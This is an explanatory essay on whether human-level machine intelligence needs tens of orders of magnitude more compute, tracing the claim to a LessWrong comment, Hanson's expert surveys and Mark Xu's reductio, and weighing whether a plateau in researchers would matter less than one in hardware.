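# Does high-level machine intelligence need tens of orders of magnitude more compute, and would a plateau in researchers matter?

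## The claim and its origin

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computer hardware, researchers who devise better methods, data, and the money to pay for them. Forecasters of when machines will match people in all areas often start by estimating how much of each input this will require, how fast the supply is growing, and what would happen if the growth stopped. Their answers differ widely, especially on hardware.

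The most extreme forecast has two parts. The first is that machines that outperform people at every task will need several tens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than anyone had when the forecast appeared. The second is that if the number of AI researchers stopped growing, it would matter less than if computing power stopped growing, because better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms.

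### An inference about Robin Hanson

Daniel_Eth, a user of the forum LessWrong, wrote the forecast, although it is attributed to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about AI for years on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The text appears in *All of Daniel_Eth's Comments + Replies*, a collection of the user's contributions to the forum. It is a comment on "Fractional progress estimates for AI timelines and implied resource requirements", a post by the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term prospects of AI. The links listed under *Draft report on AI timelines*, an older forum post, date Xu's post to 15 July 2021, so the comment was written on or after that date.

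According to Daniel_Eth, Hanson "presumably would endorse the claim" that high-level machine intelligence needs "several tens of OOM more compute than we currently have" (OOM means order of magnitude), but that "a plateauing in other inputs (such as AI researchers) won't be as relevant". Daniel_Eth is inferring Hanson's view. Hanson himself is not known to have stated the claim, and its two halves come from his writings on different subjects.

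The compute half of the claim goes back to Robin Hanson's views on how far off human-level AI is. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that twenty years of research had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview summary from the AI research project AI Impacts, reports his view that AI is probably at least a century away and perhaps several. Neither estimate is stated in terms of computation. Xu converted years into computation by assuming that hardware would keep improving for all those centuries, which gave a factor of about 10^53, and he presented the result as a reason to reject the estimate that led to it. So the "several tens" in the comment seems to be a critic's number rather than Hanson's own. Xu did think that some of Hanson's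 writing pointed to requirements of this size. He sent Hanson a draft and got no answer.

The part of the claim about algorithms is closer to something Hanson wrote. Daniel_Eth quotes it from Hanson's blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, which offers four possible explanations for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. One is that ideas for algorithms are plentiful and hardware limits how many of them people can try. Hanson seems to have favored this explanation, but he qualified its consequences with "if true" and asked his readers for other explanations. The post doesn't discuss how much compute human-level AI would take, and it is unclear whether Hanson would endorse the combined claim.

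### Compute, methods and people

Orders of magnitude are easy to misjudge because each one multiplies the total by ten. Three are a factor of a thousand, six are a factor of a million, and forty are a factor of one followed by forty zeros.

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measis an amount of computation, while FLOP per second is a speed. People confuse the two, and Daniel_Eth corrected one such mistake in another comment. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. That figure cannot be a speed, because the fastest supercomputer in the world at the time of the comment reached only about 10^18 FLOP per second. At full speed, such a machine would do 10^23 operations in a little over a day.

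GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP is also what "currently have" meant when Daniel_Eth wrote, since Xu took that training run as the frontier. One could argue for a higher starting point, because the same supercomputer running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, some two and a half orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 took. But if "several tens" means forty, the target is 10^63 FLOP, and starting a couple of orders higher makes little difference. The growth of training runs since then doesn't settle the claim either way, because a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute covers only three of the forty orders of magnitude.

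All of these figures are for training compute, the total FLOP used to train one model. They exclude experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas before the final run. The distinction matters for Hanson, who explains algorithmic gains mainly by how many ideas people have the resources to test.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the field's switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling text, to transformers, the kind behind modern chatbots. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer with ten times the hardware and methods that need a tenth of the computation has a hundred times the effective compute. *What does 10x-ing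 effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI systems take over algorithmic research from people. Even that explosive progress would cover only a small part of forty orders.

Any statement about "the compute required" therefore needs a date for the algorithms. The model in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts with the FLOP needed to train human-level AI using the methods of 2020, with some probability that no amount would be enough, and treats algorithmic progress as a separate factor that reduces the requirement. Xu's figure instead counts the physical compute available after centuries in which methods would also have been improving. If algorithms kept pace with hardware over that time, as Hanson thinks they roughly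 have so far, the requirement in effective compute would be about twice as many orders of magnitude. Daniel_Eth's sentence can be read either way. The literal reading, that more physical compute is needed than we have, is the more extreme.

Researcher inputs are simpler: the number of people working on AI, adjusted for their quality where a source makes the adjustment.

### What "every task" demands

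The milestone in the comment, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and requires only that someone could build the machines, not that anyone uses them.

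This is a very high bar. "Every task" includes manual work, so a system that proves theorems but cannot wire a new house would not qualify. Neither would a robot that wires the house well but at ten times an electrician's wage. The price condition is also in slight tension with the compute requirement, because HLMI that takes 10^63 FLOP to train would still have to run for less than people earn, which presupposes that computation has become extraordinarily cheap. Hanson's own phrase, "human level abilities", does not include a price condition.

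Small changes in wording can change the forecasts substantially. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the similar-sounding "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, but full automation the same chance only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest, among other things, that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may start predicting what employers would adopt instead of what is feasible.

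Other writers deliberately use less demanding definitions. AI Impacts (2014) uses "human-level AI" for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and warns that the phrase has several variants. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which excludes physical work such as an electrician's. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is much narrower still. It is a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave it a substantial chance of arriving by 2027.

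With algorithms held fixed, HLMI must need at least as much compute as AI that does all cognitive tasks, which must need at least as much as a superhuman coder. So it could be true both that superhuman coders are close and that HLMI needs vastly more compute. The gap may not last, though. The AI 2027 forecasters expect a superhuman coder to speed up AI research substantially, which would presumably reduce the compute needed for both of the more demanding kinds of AI.

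### Pulling the claim apart

Daniel_Eth claims in a comment that HLMI needs several tens of orders of magnitude more compute than existed in 2021. He also claims that progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms, and that a plateau in the number of researchers would therefore matter less than a plateau in compute. Neither of these last two claims depends on how much compute HLMI needs.

The compute requirement in the comment could be right or wrong regardless of where better algorithms come from. If HLMI needs only a thousand times more training compute than GPT-3 used, and every good algorithm of recent decades came from people with bigger machines to try things on, then the requirement is far too high, HLMI may be near, and a freeze on hiring would hardly delay it. If HLMI instead takes 10^63 FLOP, and better algorithms come from clever people with pencil and paper who would have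 had the same ideas on slower computers, then the requirement is correct and the rest of the comment is false.

A very large compute requirement could make researchers matter more. Hardware eventually runs into physical limits, and Xu concedes that his extrapolation goes past them. If hardware can never supply forty more orders of magnitude of compute, researchers will have to find better methods to make up the difference.

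People also argue for the proposition about algorithms without taking a view on HLMI. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, came from innovations that pay off more at larger scale. If so, apparent algorithmic progress may depend heavily on growing compute. A reader can accept that and still expect HLMI within a few years.

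The claim about algorithms supports the claim about researchers less strongly than the "therefore" suggests. Even if new ideas depend on more hardware, people still have to think of the experiments, run them and notice which ones worked. If each experiment takes a computer and a person, ten times the computers with the same number of people may yield far less than ten times the discoveries. Hardware could be the main cause of past algorithmic progress because researchers were never the scarce input, and a long plateau in their number would make them scarce.

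### A plateau and a cut

A plateau means that an input, such as the number of researchers, stays at its present level instead of growing. A cut means that there is less of the input than there is now, or than there would otherwise have been, and it can have quite different effects from a plateau.

A field with 1,000 researchers that doubles in size every decade has 8,000 after thirty years. If a policy halves the workforce at the outset but doesn't change the growth rate, the field has 4,000 after thirty years, half of what it would have had. If the workforce instead plateaus at 1,000, it has an eighth. The halved field is smaller than the plateaued one for the first ten years, when the two become equal. After that the plateaued field is smaller, by a margin that keeps growing. Over centuries, the span of the forecast Xu attacked, a plateau is therefore much more drastic than a one-time halving.

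Most of the available evidence concerns cuts. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of each of several inputs had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. For researcher effort, this meant halving the amount, but for computing it meant halving the decline in cost, so the two answers are not directly comparable. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson also considers a cut, writing that if hardware is the key, algorithms will improve even with less research funding, "if just a bit later". A short delay from a funding cut does not imply that holding the field at one size for fifty years would have an equally mild effect.

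The comment is also comparative. Daniel_Eth wrote that a plateau in researchers would not be "as relevant", which allows for it to hurt quite badly as long as a plateau in compute would hurt more. A test therefore also needs the opposite case, in which compute plateaus but the number of researchers does not. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the Chinese firm DeepSeek as a partial example. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained its model DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Better methods evidently helped a great deal. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and a firm with fewer chips than its rivals can still borrow ideas that those rivals tested on theirs, which it could not do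 if compute stood still everywhere.

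## What surveys of AI researchers say about distance and inputs

Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their fields had come in twenty years, and most said 5 or 10 percent. If those answers are right and the pace stays the same, reaching human-level ability will take centuries. Xu converted this long forecast into an amount of compute, so the claim that high-level machine intelligence needs tens of orders of magnitude more compute depends on how reliable the researchers' answers are. Another survey question, about what would have happened to AI with less of each input, is relevant to whether a plateau in researchers would matter.

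### About fifteen experts

Hanson, who worked in AI at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993, asked AI researchers how far their field had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance that had remained to human-level abilities at the start of that period. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference for AI research that uses probability, and the talks there led him to guess 5 to 10 percent. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. He kept asking people he met at workshops and talks until 2017. In 2013 he added that he meant the field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because an expert looking back can always define the field to fit whatever worked.

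In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had covered 5 percent of the distance to human level. Murray Shanahan gave 10 percent for knowledge representation and Jeff Legault 5 percent for robotics. Aaron Dollar gave robotic grasping less than 1 percent, while Claire Cardie gave natural language processing 20 percent. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in timetabling) had reached human level twenty years earlier.

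Experts on the same field also disagreed. Cardie gave language 20 percent in 2013, and Kautz gave it 10 percent in 2016. Peter Norvig gave no percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, that deeper question answering still had far to go, and that search engines had far surpassed people at recalling relevant pages. AI Impacts found his answer hard to fit into its table, but it may be better than a number, since it is unclear what unit of distance the others had in mind.

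Hanson also asked whether progress was speeding up. Three people said the pace was steady, four saw acceleration, two saw a slowdown, and the other six did not answer or were not asked. Nobody reported acceleration before 2014. Of the four who saw acceleration, three said it had begun only in the last few years, roughly when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) spread through the field.

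### From a fraction to a date

If someone has watched a field for T years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level, then at a constant pace the whole distance takes T/f years, and T/f − T years remain. Mitchell's answer of 5 percent in twenty years gives 20/0.05 = 400 years in total, with 380 remaining. She answered in 2012, so her field would reach human level in 2392, 372 years after 2020.

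AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) applied this calculation to all of Hanson's answers, and the median was also 372 years. Small changes in f change the result a lot. If Mitchell had said 4 percent, her date would have been a century later, and if she had said 10 percent, it would have been two centuries earlier. People answering casually after a talk tend to round to numbers like 5 and 10.

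The same analysis also covers a larger sample, from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts and its collaborators asked respondents which area they had worked in longest, for how long, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered since they started. T was therefore the time each person had worked in the area instead of a fixed twenty years. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers and dropped those that put the area at or past human level.

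| Who answered | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| All 2016 respondents | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Answering for machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Answering for a narrower area | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

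(The last two groups add up to more than 107, so they must overlap or one of the counts is wrong.)

To move from estimates for subfields to one for AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This is optimistic for HLMI, which arrives only when the slowest field gets there, and Dollar's answer for robotic grasping implies nearly two thousand more years. But the fields may not advance separately. If a method from one field works in most of the others, the past pace of the slow fields is a poor guide to their future progress.

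The answers for machine learning as a whole are also odd. Human-level machine learning would presumably include human-level performance in each of its branches, so it should arrive later than human-level performance in the typical branch, but respondents put it twelve years earlier.

### Why experience lengthens the forecast

In a February 2020 email, Hanson suggested that the gap between 372 years and 36 arose because he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field. He proposed that AI Impacts do the same. Only eight respondents to the 2016 survey qualified, and their median was 142 years, about four times the figure for the whole sample.

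Veterans and newcomers could both describe the same history accurately. Suppose a field covers 2 percent of the distance in fifteen years and another 10 percent in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years has seen 12 percent and extrapolates to 147 more years. A newcomer who saw only the last five has seen the field cover 10 of the 98 points that remained, which implies 44 more years. AI Impacts suggests that something like this may explain the difference, since 67 percent of the 2016 respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. The newcomer's estimate is right if the recent pace lasts, and too late if progress accelerates further. The veteran's average is the better guide if the last five years were a burst.

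The same pattern could also arise if people answer "about a tenth" however long they have worked in the field. In this example, the veteran says 12 percent and the newcomer about 10, despite the large difference in their experience. If people do answer this way, newcomers' short forecasts would reflect their short careers more than fast progress. AI Impacts allows for a similar possibility, that less experienced researchers overrate the progress they have seen.

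Seniority does not explain the whole gap, because 142 is still far from 372. But eight people are too few for a reliable median, and Hanson's list included fields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation that were not in the 2016 sample.

### Inside and outside views

Hanson argues that answers to the fraction question deserve more trust than predicted dates. He calls the extrapolation an "outside view" calculation because it relies on how long similar work has taken. Taking an inside view means picturing the remaining steps and guessing how long each will take, and people who do this for their own projects tend to finish much later than they expected. An expert who answers Hanson's question only has to report what has already happened. His conclusion, at least a century, is more cautious than the arithmetic, which gives 180 years for an answer of 10 percent and 380 years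 for 5 percent.

In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015), lead author of the HLMI surveys, noted that researchers who gave a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while Hanson's experts described progress that would take far longer. One of the nine explanations she lists is that inside views are overoptimistic. Another is that Hanson's conversational method somehow led the experts to agree with him, since their answers matched his own. A third is that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills.

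One of her explanations is that experts may think of steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", although the distance covered each year keeps increasing. If a field has come 5 percent of the way to human level and that total doubles every twenty years, it gets there in about 86 years, instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace. An expert could truthfully give Hanson both of the answers he typically heard, 5 percent and no acceleration, and still expect human-level AI within a century.

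Grace wanted someone to check whether the difference came from the kind of question or just from Hanson's small, casual sample. The 2016 survey made this possible because AI Impacts had also asked for dates. One version of the direct question gave a median of 2056, the same year the fractions implied, though other versions agreed less well. When Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023, the fractions implied human-level performance in a respondent's area in 19 years, while the direct question gave 24 years for HLMI. So in a large sample, the fraction question doesn't produce the later dates we would expect if it corrected people's optimism.

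Hanson could fairly reply that an outside view needs a long record, which most of these respondents did not have. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. But his case then depends on about fifteen conversations and eight survey answers. The reply also doesn't settle which part of the past to extrapolate from. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17 percent said it had been faster in the first.

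### With half of each input

The 2023 survey's question about halved inputs gives some support to the second half of the claim. Grace and colleagues asked about five inputs: researcher effort, the decline in computing costs, the effort put into datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the decline in computing costs would have hurt AI progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt it least.

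This ranking fits Daniel_Eth's comment, but the unequal sizes of the cuts may explain it. Respondents had to imagine computing costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs actually fell by a factor of 100, the imagined fall is a factor of 10, so each dollar buys a tenth of the computation it actually did, while researcher effort is only halved. The two cuts are the same size only if costs fell by a factor of four. If costs fell further, one would expect the compute cut to have a larger effect even if the two inputs mattered equally.

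Respondents thought that all five inputs had contributed substantially, and their estimates were fairly even across them. Grace and colleagues write that this "cuts against a common narrative that progress in cheap computing is the dominant driver".

The five inputs overlap. Funding pays for both researchers and computers, and researchers largely produce better algorithms. Respondents who agree with Hanson that hardware limits the search for algorithms would have to decide whether to attribute algorithms missed because of slower hardware to computing, and they may have decided differently. The low rank of algorithms also fits poorly with the reason Daniel_Eth gives for his view. If halving algorithmic progress would have reduced AI progress relatively little, then hardware probably helped mainly in other ways, such as by letting developers train larger models.

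Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, because Grace and colleagues got many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected. An answer of 100 percent for researcher effort means that half the effort would have produced no progress, which is very hard to believe.

AI Impacts published a fourth round of the survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on it from a Hungarian business site, does not mention halved inputs, so this section relies on the 2023 answers. A much smaller poll from October 2026 bears on the issue indirectly. The outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers what AGI would take, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Just over half said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. If the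 majority is right, more compute for today's methods will not be enough, but the poll does not show whether the breakthrough will come from more researchers or from more experiments on better hardware.

### The newest dates

The direct forecasts have moved much closer. According to Portfolio, respondents in the fourth round gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, and only eight of those years are due to the passage of time. The 50 percent date for the automation of all occupations was still 2098. AI Impacts collected the fourth-round answers in December 2024, well over a year before they were published.

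The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent answers from its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance and, if it happens, the year 2050. For superforecasters, the year was 2047.

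These dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, although the target is easier. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as the human, so it could fall well short of HLMI. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and dropping that assumption widens the gap. If one treats the median answers as a single person's forecast, there is an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050, which gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 overall. The overall chance reaches 50 percent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

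### How far to trust the answers

The forecast dates depend on whether the survey asks about tasks or occupations, and also on how it asks about probability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents when HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. The first group put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published forecast weights the two equally because nobody knows which wording is more accurate.

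Survey results also depend on who responds, and the biases may run in opposite directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts recruits authors from six publication venues, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person invited.

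Expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster, as Grace and colleagues concede, and the record so far is mixed. Of 18 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, respondents moved 15 to later dates, which suggests that the 2016 group had been too optimistic about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be too pessimistic. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

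These forecasts aren't stated in FLOP, but their dates still bear on the compute requirement. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2042 can hardly also believe that it needs forty orders of magnitude more physical compute than existed in 2021, since training runs would have to grow about eightyfold every year. The typical respondent must therefore have a far smaller requirement in mind, or no particular figure. The claim is thus unusual among AI researchers, but their forecasts are so sensitive to wording that they are weak evidence against it.

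## From years of progress to an amount of compute

To convert the experts' percentages into FLOP, Xu relies on how fast computing power grew over the years the experts were describing, and assumes that it keeps growing at that rate until machines reach human level.

### Thousandfold steps

In the twenty years that Hanson first asked about, the compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude. If those years covered 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, and every further thousandfold increase covers another 10 percent, the whole distance takes ten increases, or 30 orders of magnitude. If each increase covers 5 percent instead, it takes twenty increases, or 60 orders. One increase had happened by the time the experts answered, so 27 to 57 orders remained.

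Xu's own version is more careful. He separated the money people can spend on a training run from the computation that each dollar buys. He assumed that spending grows with the world economy, at 3.5 percent a year, which over 372 years (the median in Hanson's survey) multiplies it by about 10^5. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and 372 years contain about 48 such periods, so each dollar would buy 10^48 times as much. Together that makes 10^53. Starting from the 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 took, the largest training run in 2393 would use 10^76 FLOP. (Xu rounded both exponents down. Without the rounding, the growth is nearly 10^54.)

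These rates amount to about 40 percent growth a year, which is ordinary for computing. Xu cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that computer performance improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, or 12 to 14 orders of magnitude, over the twentieth century. The forecast therefore implies about four more centuries of improvement at the twentieth century's rate.

The same calculation works for the shorter forecasts that AI Impacts derived from its 2016 survey. Xu gives the result for 142 years, and the last two rows below use his rates.

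| Whose answers | Median years | Growth in compute | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 | 10^53 | 10^76 FLOP |
| 2016 respondents, at least 20 years in their area | 142 | 10^20 | 10^43 FLOP |
| 2016 respondents, at least 10 years | 86 | 10^12 | 10^35 FLOP |
| All 2016 respondents | 36 | 10^5 | 10^28 FLOP |

Every seven years added to the forecast multiplies the required compute by ten. For Melanie Mitchell, changing the answer from 5 percent to 4 adds a century, and therefore about 14 orders of magnitude of compute. That is more than the whole advance of the twentieth century by Nordhaus's estimate. It is hard to believe that anyone's impression of a field is precise enough to support a difference that large.

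All four figures also leave out the compute growth that came from developers spending a rising share of the economy on AI. That share rose very quickly after 2012. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest deep learning runs grew tenfold a year for several years. Including past growth in spending would raise every figure in the table, probably the last one most. Hanson's experts were mostly looking back at the 1990s and 2000s, before the surge, while many respondents in 2016 had only a few years of experience, mostly during it. If their 36 years required tenfold growth every year, the largest run would reach 10^59 FLOP. That overstates the problem, since most researchers never had access to the largest runs. Still, as Xu points out, nobody could pay for thirty years of tenfold annual growth, so the problem affects even the short forecasts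 to some degree.

These figures are for the typical subfield. Hanson expects a broadly capable AI to take longer, he says in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy of brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains). *AGI Timelines* (2016), a response on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that slow subfields matter if they are kinds of task, such as vision, but not if they are approaches, such as genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select solutions), because one successful approach can make the others obsolete.

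### Xu's argument in steps

Xu's argument is a reductio, which accepts a position in order to derive something unbelievable from it:

1. Experts report that their fields covered about 5 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, at a steady pace.
2. The pace will stay the same, so human-level AI is about 372 years away.
3. The fields kept up that pace only because their inputs, especially compute, grew exponentially. Keeping it up will take the same growth.
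4. Over 372 years, this growth multiplies compute by 10^53.
5. Human-level AI cannot need that much, because evolution produced human intelligence with far less.
6. So something in the first three steps is wrong.

Xu rejects the second step. He thinks experts will report faster and faster progress as compute grows, and most of the progress will come in the last few orders of magnitude. But one could instead reject the third step, which would leave Hanson's estimate of centuries unchanged.

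### Compute that happens to be available

Suppose a lexicographer finishes a tenth of a dictionary in twenty years, while computers get a thousand times faster. At that pace she needs another 180 years, and by the end computers will be 10^27 times faster than they are now, though finishing the dictionary doesn't require that speed. Similarly, people would have 10^76 FLOP in 2393 if past growth continued, but human-level AI needs that much only if growth in compute produced the progress.

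Even with unlimited compute, researchers might not know how to build a human-level machine. Similarly, Hanson said in his interview with AI Impacts that people could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, so having as much hardware as an insect is not enough. If that is right, researchers could spend most of those centuries learning how to do many small things, long after the hardware was adequate.

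This reply would weaken Hanson's own case, though. If hardware limits how many ideas researchers can try, as he seems to think, then past progress did depend on growth in compute and Xu's third step is about right. If it doesn't, we can't use 10^53 to estimate what human-level AI requires. This argument for "several tens" therefore assumes that hardware drove most of the progress. *AGI Timelines* puts the chance that hardware gains enabled algorithmic gains at less than 50 percent, because a common cause would explain their similar rates of improvement equally well.

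Even if compute drives progress, the calculation works only if the relationship is logarithmic, with every tenfold increase in compute covering the same share of the distance to human level. On Hanson's figures, that share is between 1.7 and 3.3 percent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that AI had gone through about 9 or 10 orders of magnitude of compute in the past ten years. By Hanson's figures, that decade should have covered 15 to 33 percent of the distance. Anyone who thinks it covered much more has a reason to reject the logarithmic rule or the percentages. Erdil and Besiroglu do not give a percentage themselves. They prefer to compare the core capabilities AI gained over the period with the ones it still lacks, and they expect AGI in about three decades.

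### When the growth stops

Xu concedes that hardware cannot improve at the old rate for 372 years. But if each tenfold increase in compute covers a fixed share of the distance, slower growth only delays the increases. Hanson's forecast becomes 500 or 1,000 years, and the compute required is the same absurd amount. If hardware stops improving for good after, say, twenty more orders of magnitude, human-level AI never arrives by this route.

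In a blog post defending *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that hardware progress partly drives AI progress, and that hardware would probably improve more slowly in the coming decades than it had in the past, relative to other areas of innovation. If other things also drive AI progress, AI could keep improving after hardware slowed, and would reach high-level machine intelligence with less compute than Xu calculated.

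Hanson also told AI Impacts that the extrapolation applies only while researchers have similar problems, tools and incentives, and that "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant". The years after 2012 look like a change of regime. Compute had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and the compute used in the largest training runs began growing a thousandfold every three. Hanson knew about much of this when he was interviewed in 2019, but still did not think the boom was different from earlier ones. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was an unusually large advance, but thought computing had seen comparable ones over the previous 70 years.

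### What 5 percent might mean

Xu explains his objection to the second step with an example about money. One dollar growing at 10 percent a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. A billion is a tenth of ten billion, so someone who multiplies the time so far by ten will expect the total to be 2,174 years, about nine times the actual figure. If they measure progress by counting zeros instead, they are a tenth of the way at ten dollars, after 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer.

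Hanson didn't tell his experts which way to count. An expert who thinks of ability the way most people think of wealth could say "5 percent" even if the field were fairly close in time to its goal. If the distance covered doubles every twenty years, a field at 5 percent needs 86 years to get there. Compute would grow by about 12 orders of magnitude in that time at Xu's rates, so 41 of the 53 orders of magnitude would be unnecessary.

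Xu suspects that people do judge ability this way, because of how they would judge a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have brains more than a tenth the size of ours. When they appeared, more than 99 percent of the time that evolution took to produce humans had passed, and more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size had happened. But an expert who saw an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee would probably put it at much less than 90 percent of human level, since it could not read, do arithmetic or hold down a job. If AI develops in a similar way, experts will report small percentages until shortly before it reaches human level.

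Hanson instead attributes most of the gap between chimpanzees and people to accumulated culture. He told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his view, a few modest abilities, such as watching others closely, copying them, and controlling the hands and mouth precisely, let people build on what earlier generations had learned. So a small improvement in an AI's "brain" need not produce a sudden leap in what it can do. However, an AI can train on what people have already written down, and may not have to accumulate a culture of its own. Hanson also agrees that modest changes took humans past a threshold, which fits Xu's picture of a late acceleration.

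He has a more general argument for steady progress. Most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few bigger ones. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small part of all citations. If intelligence is also a collection of many tools, each useful for a limited range of things, then no single discovery will provide most of the progress AI needs. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump, but Xu's argument doesn't depend on one. The dollar in his example grows by a steady 10 percent every year, and nine-tenths of the ten billion still arrive in the last 24 years.

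### Jobs along a logarithmic scale

The best case for Hanson starts from jobs instead of expert impressions. In his blog post *Lognormal Jobs*, he argues that exponential progress in computing need not have an exponential effect on society. Suppose that each kind of job needs a particular level of computing power before a computer can replace the worker, and that these levels have a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Exponentially growing computing power moves along the logarithmic scale at a constant speed, so it reaches roughly the same number of new jobs each year. Computers can then become a thousand times more powerful every twenty years and still displace workers at a steady rate, which Hanson says is roughly what we see.

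(The rate isn't exactly constant. It follows the bell curve, so displacement starts slowly, speeds up toward the middle and slows down again. With a wide enough curve, it looks steady for a long time.)

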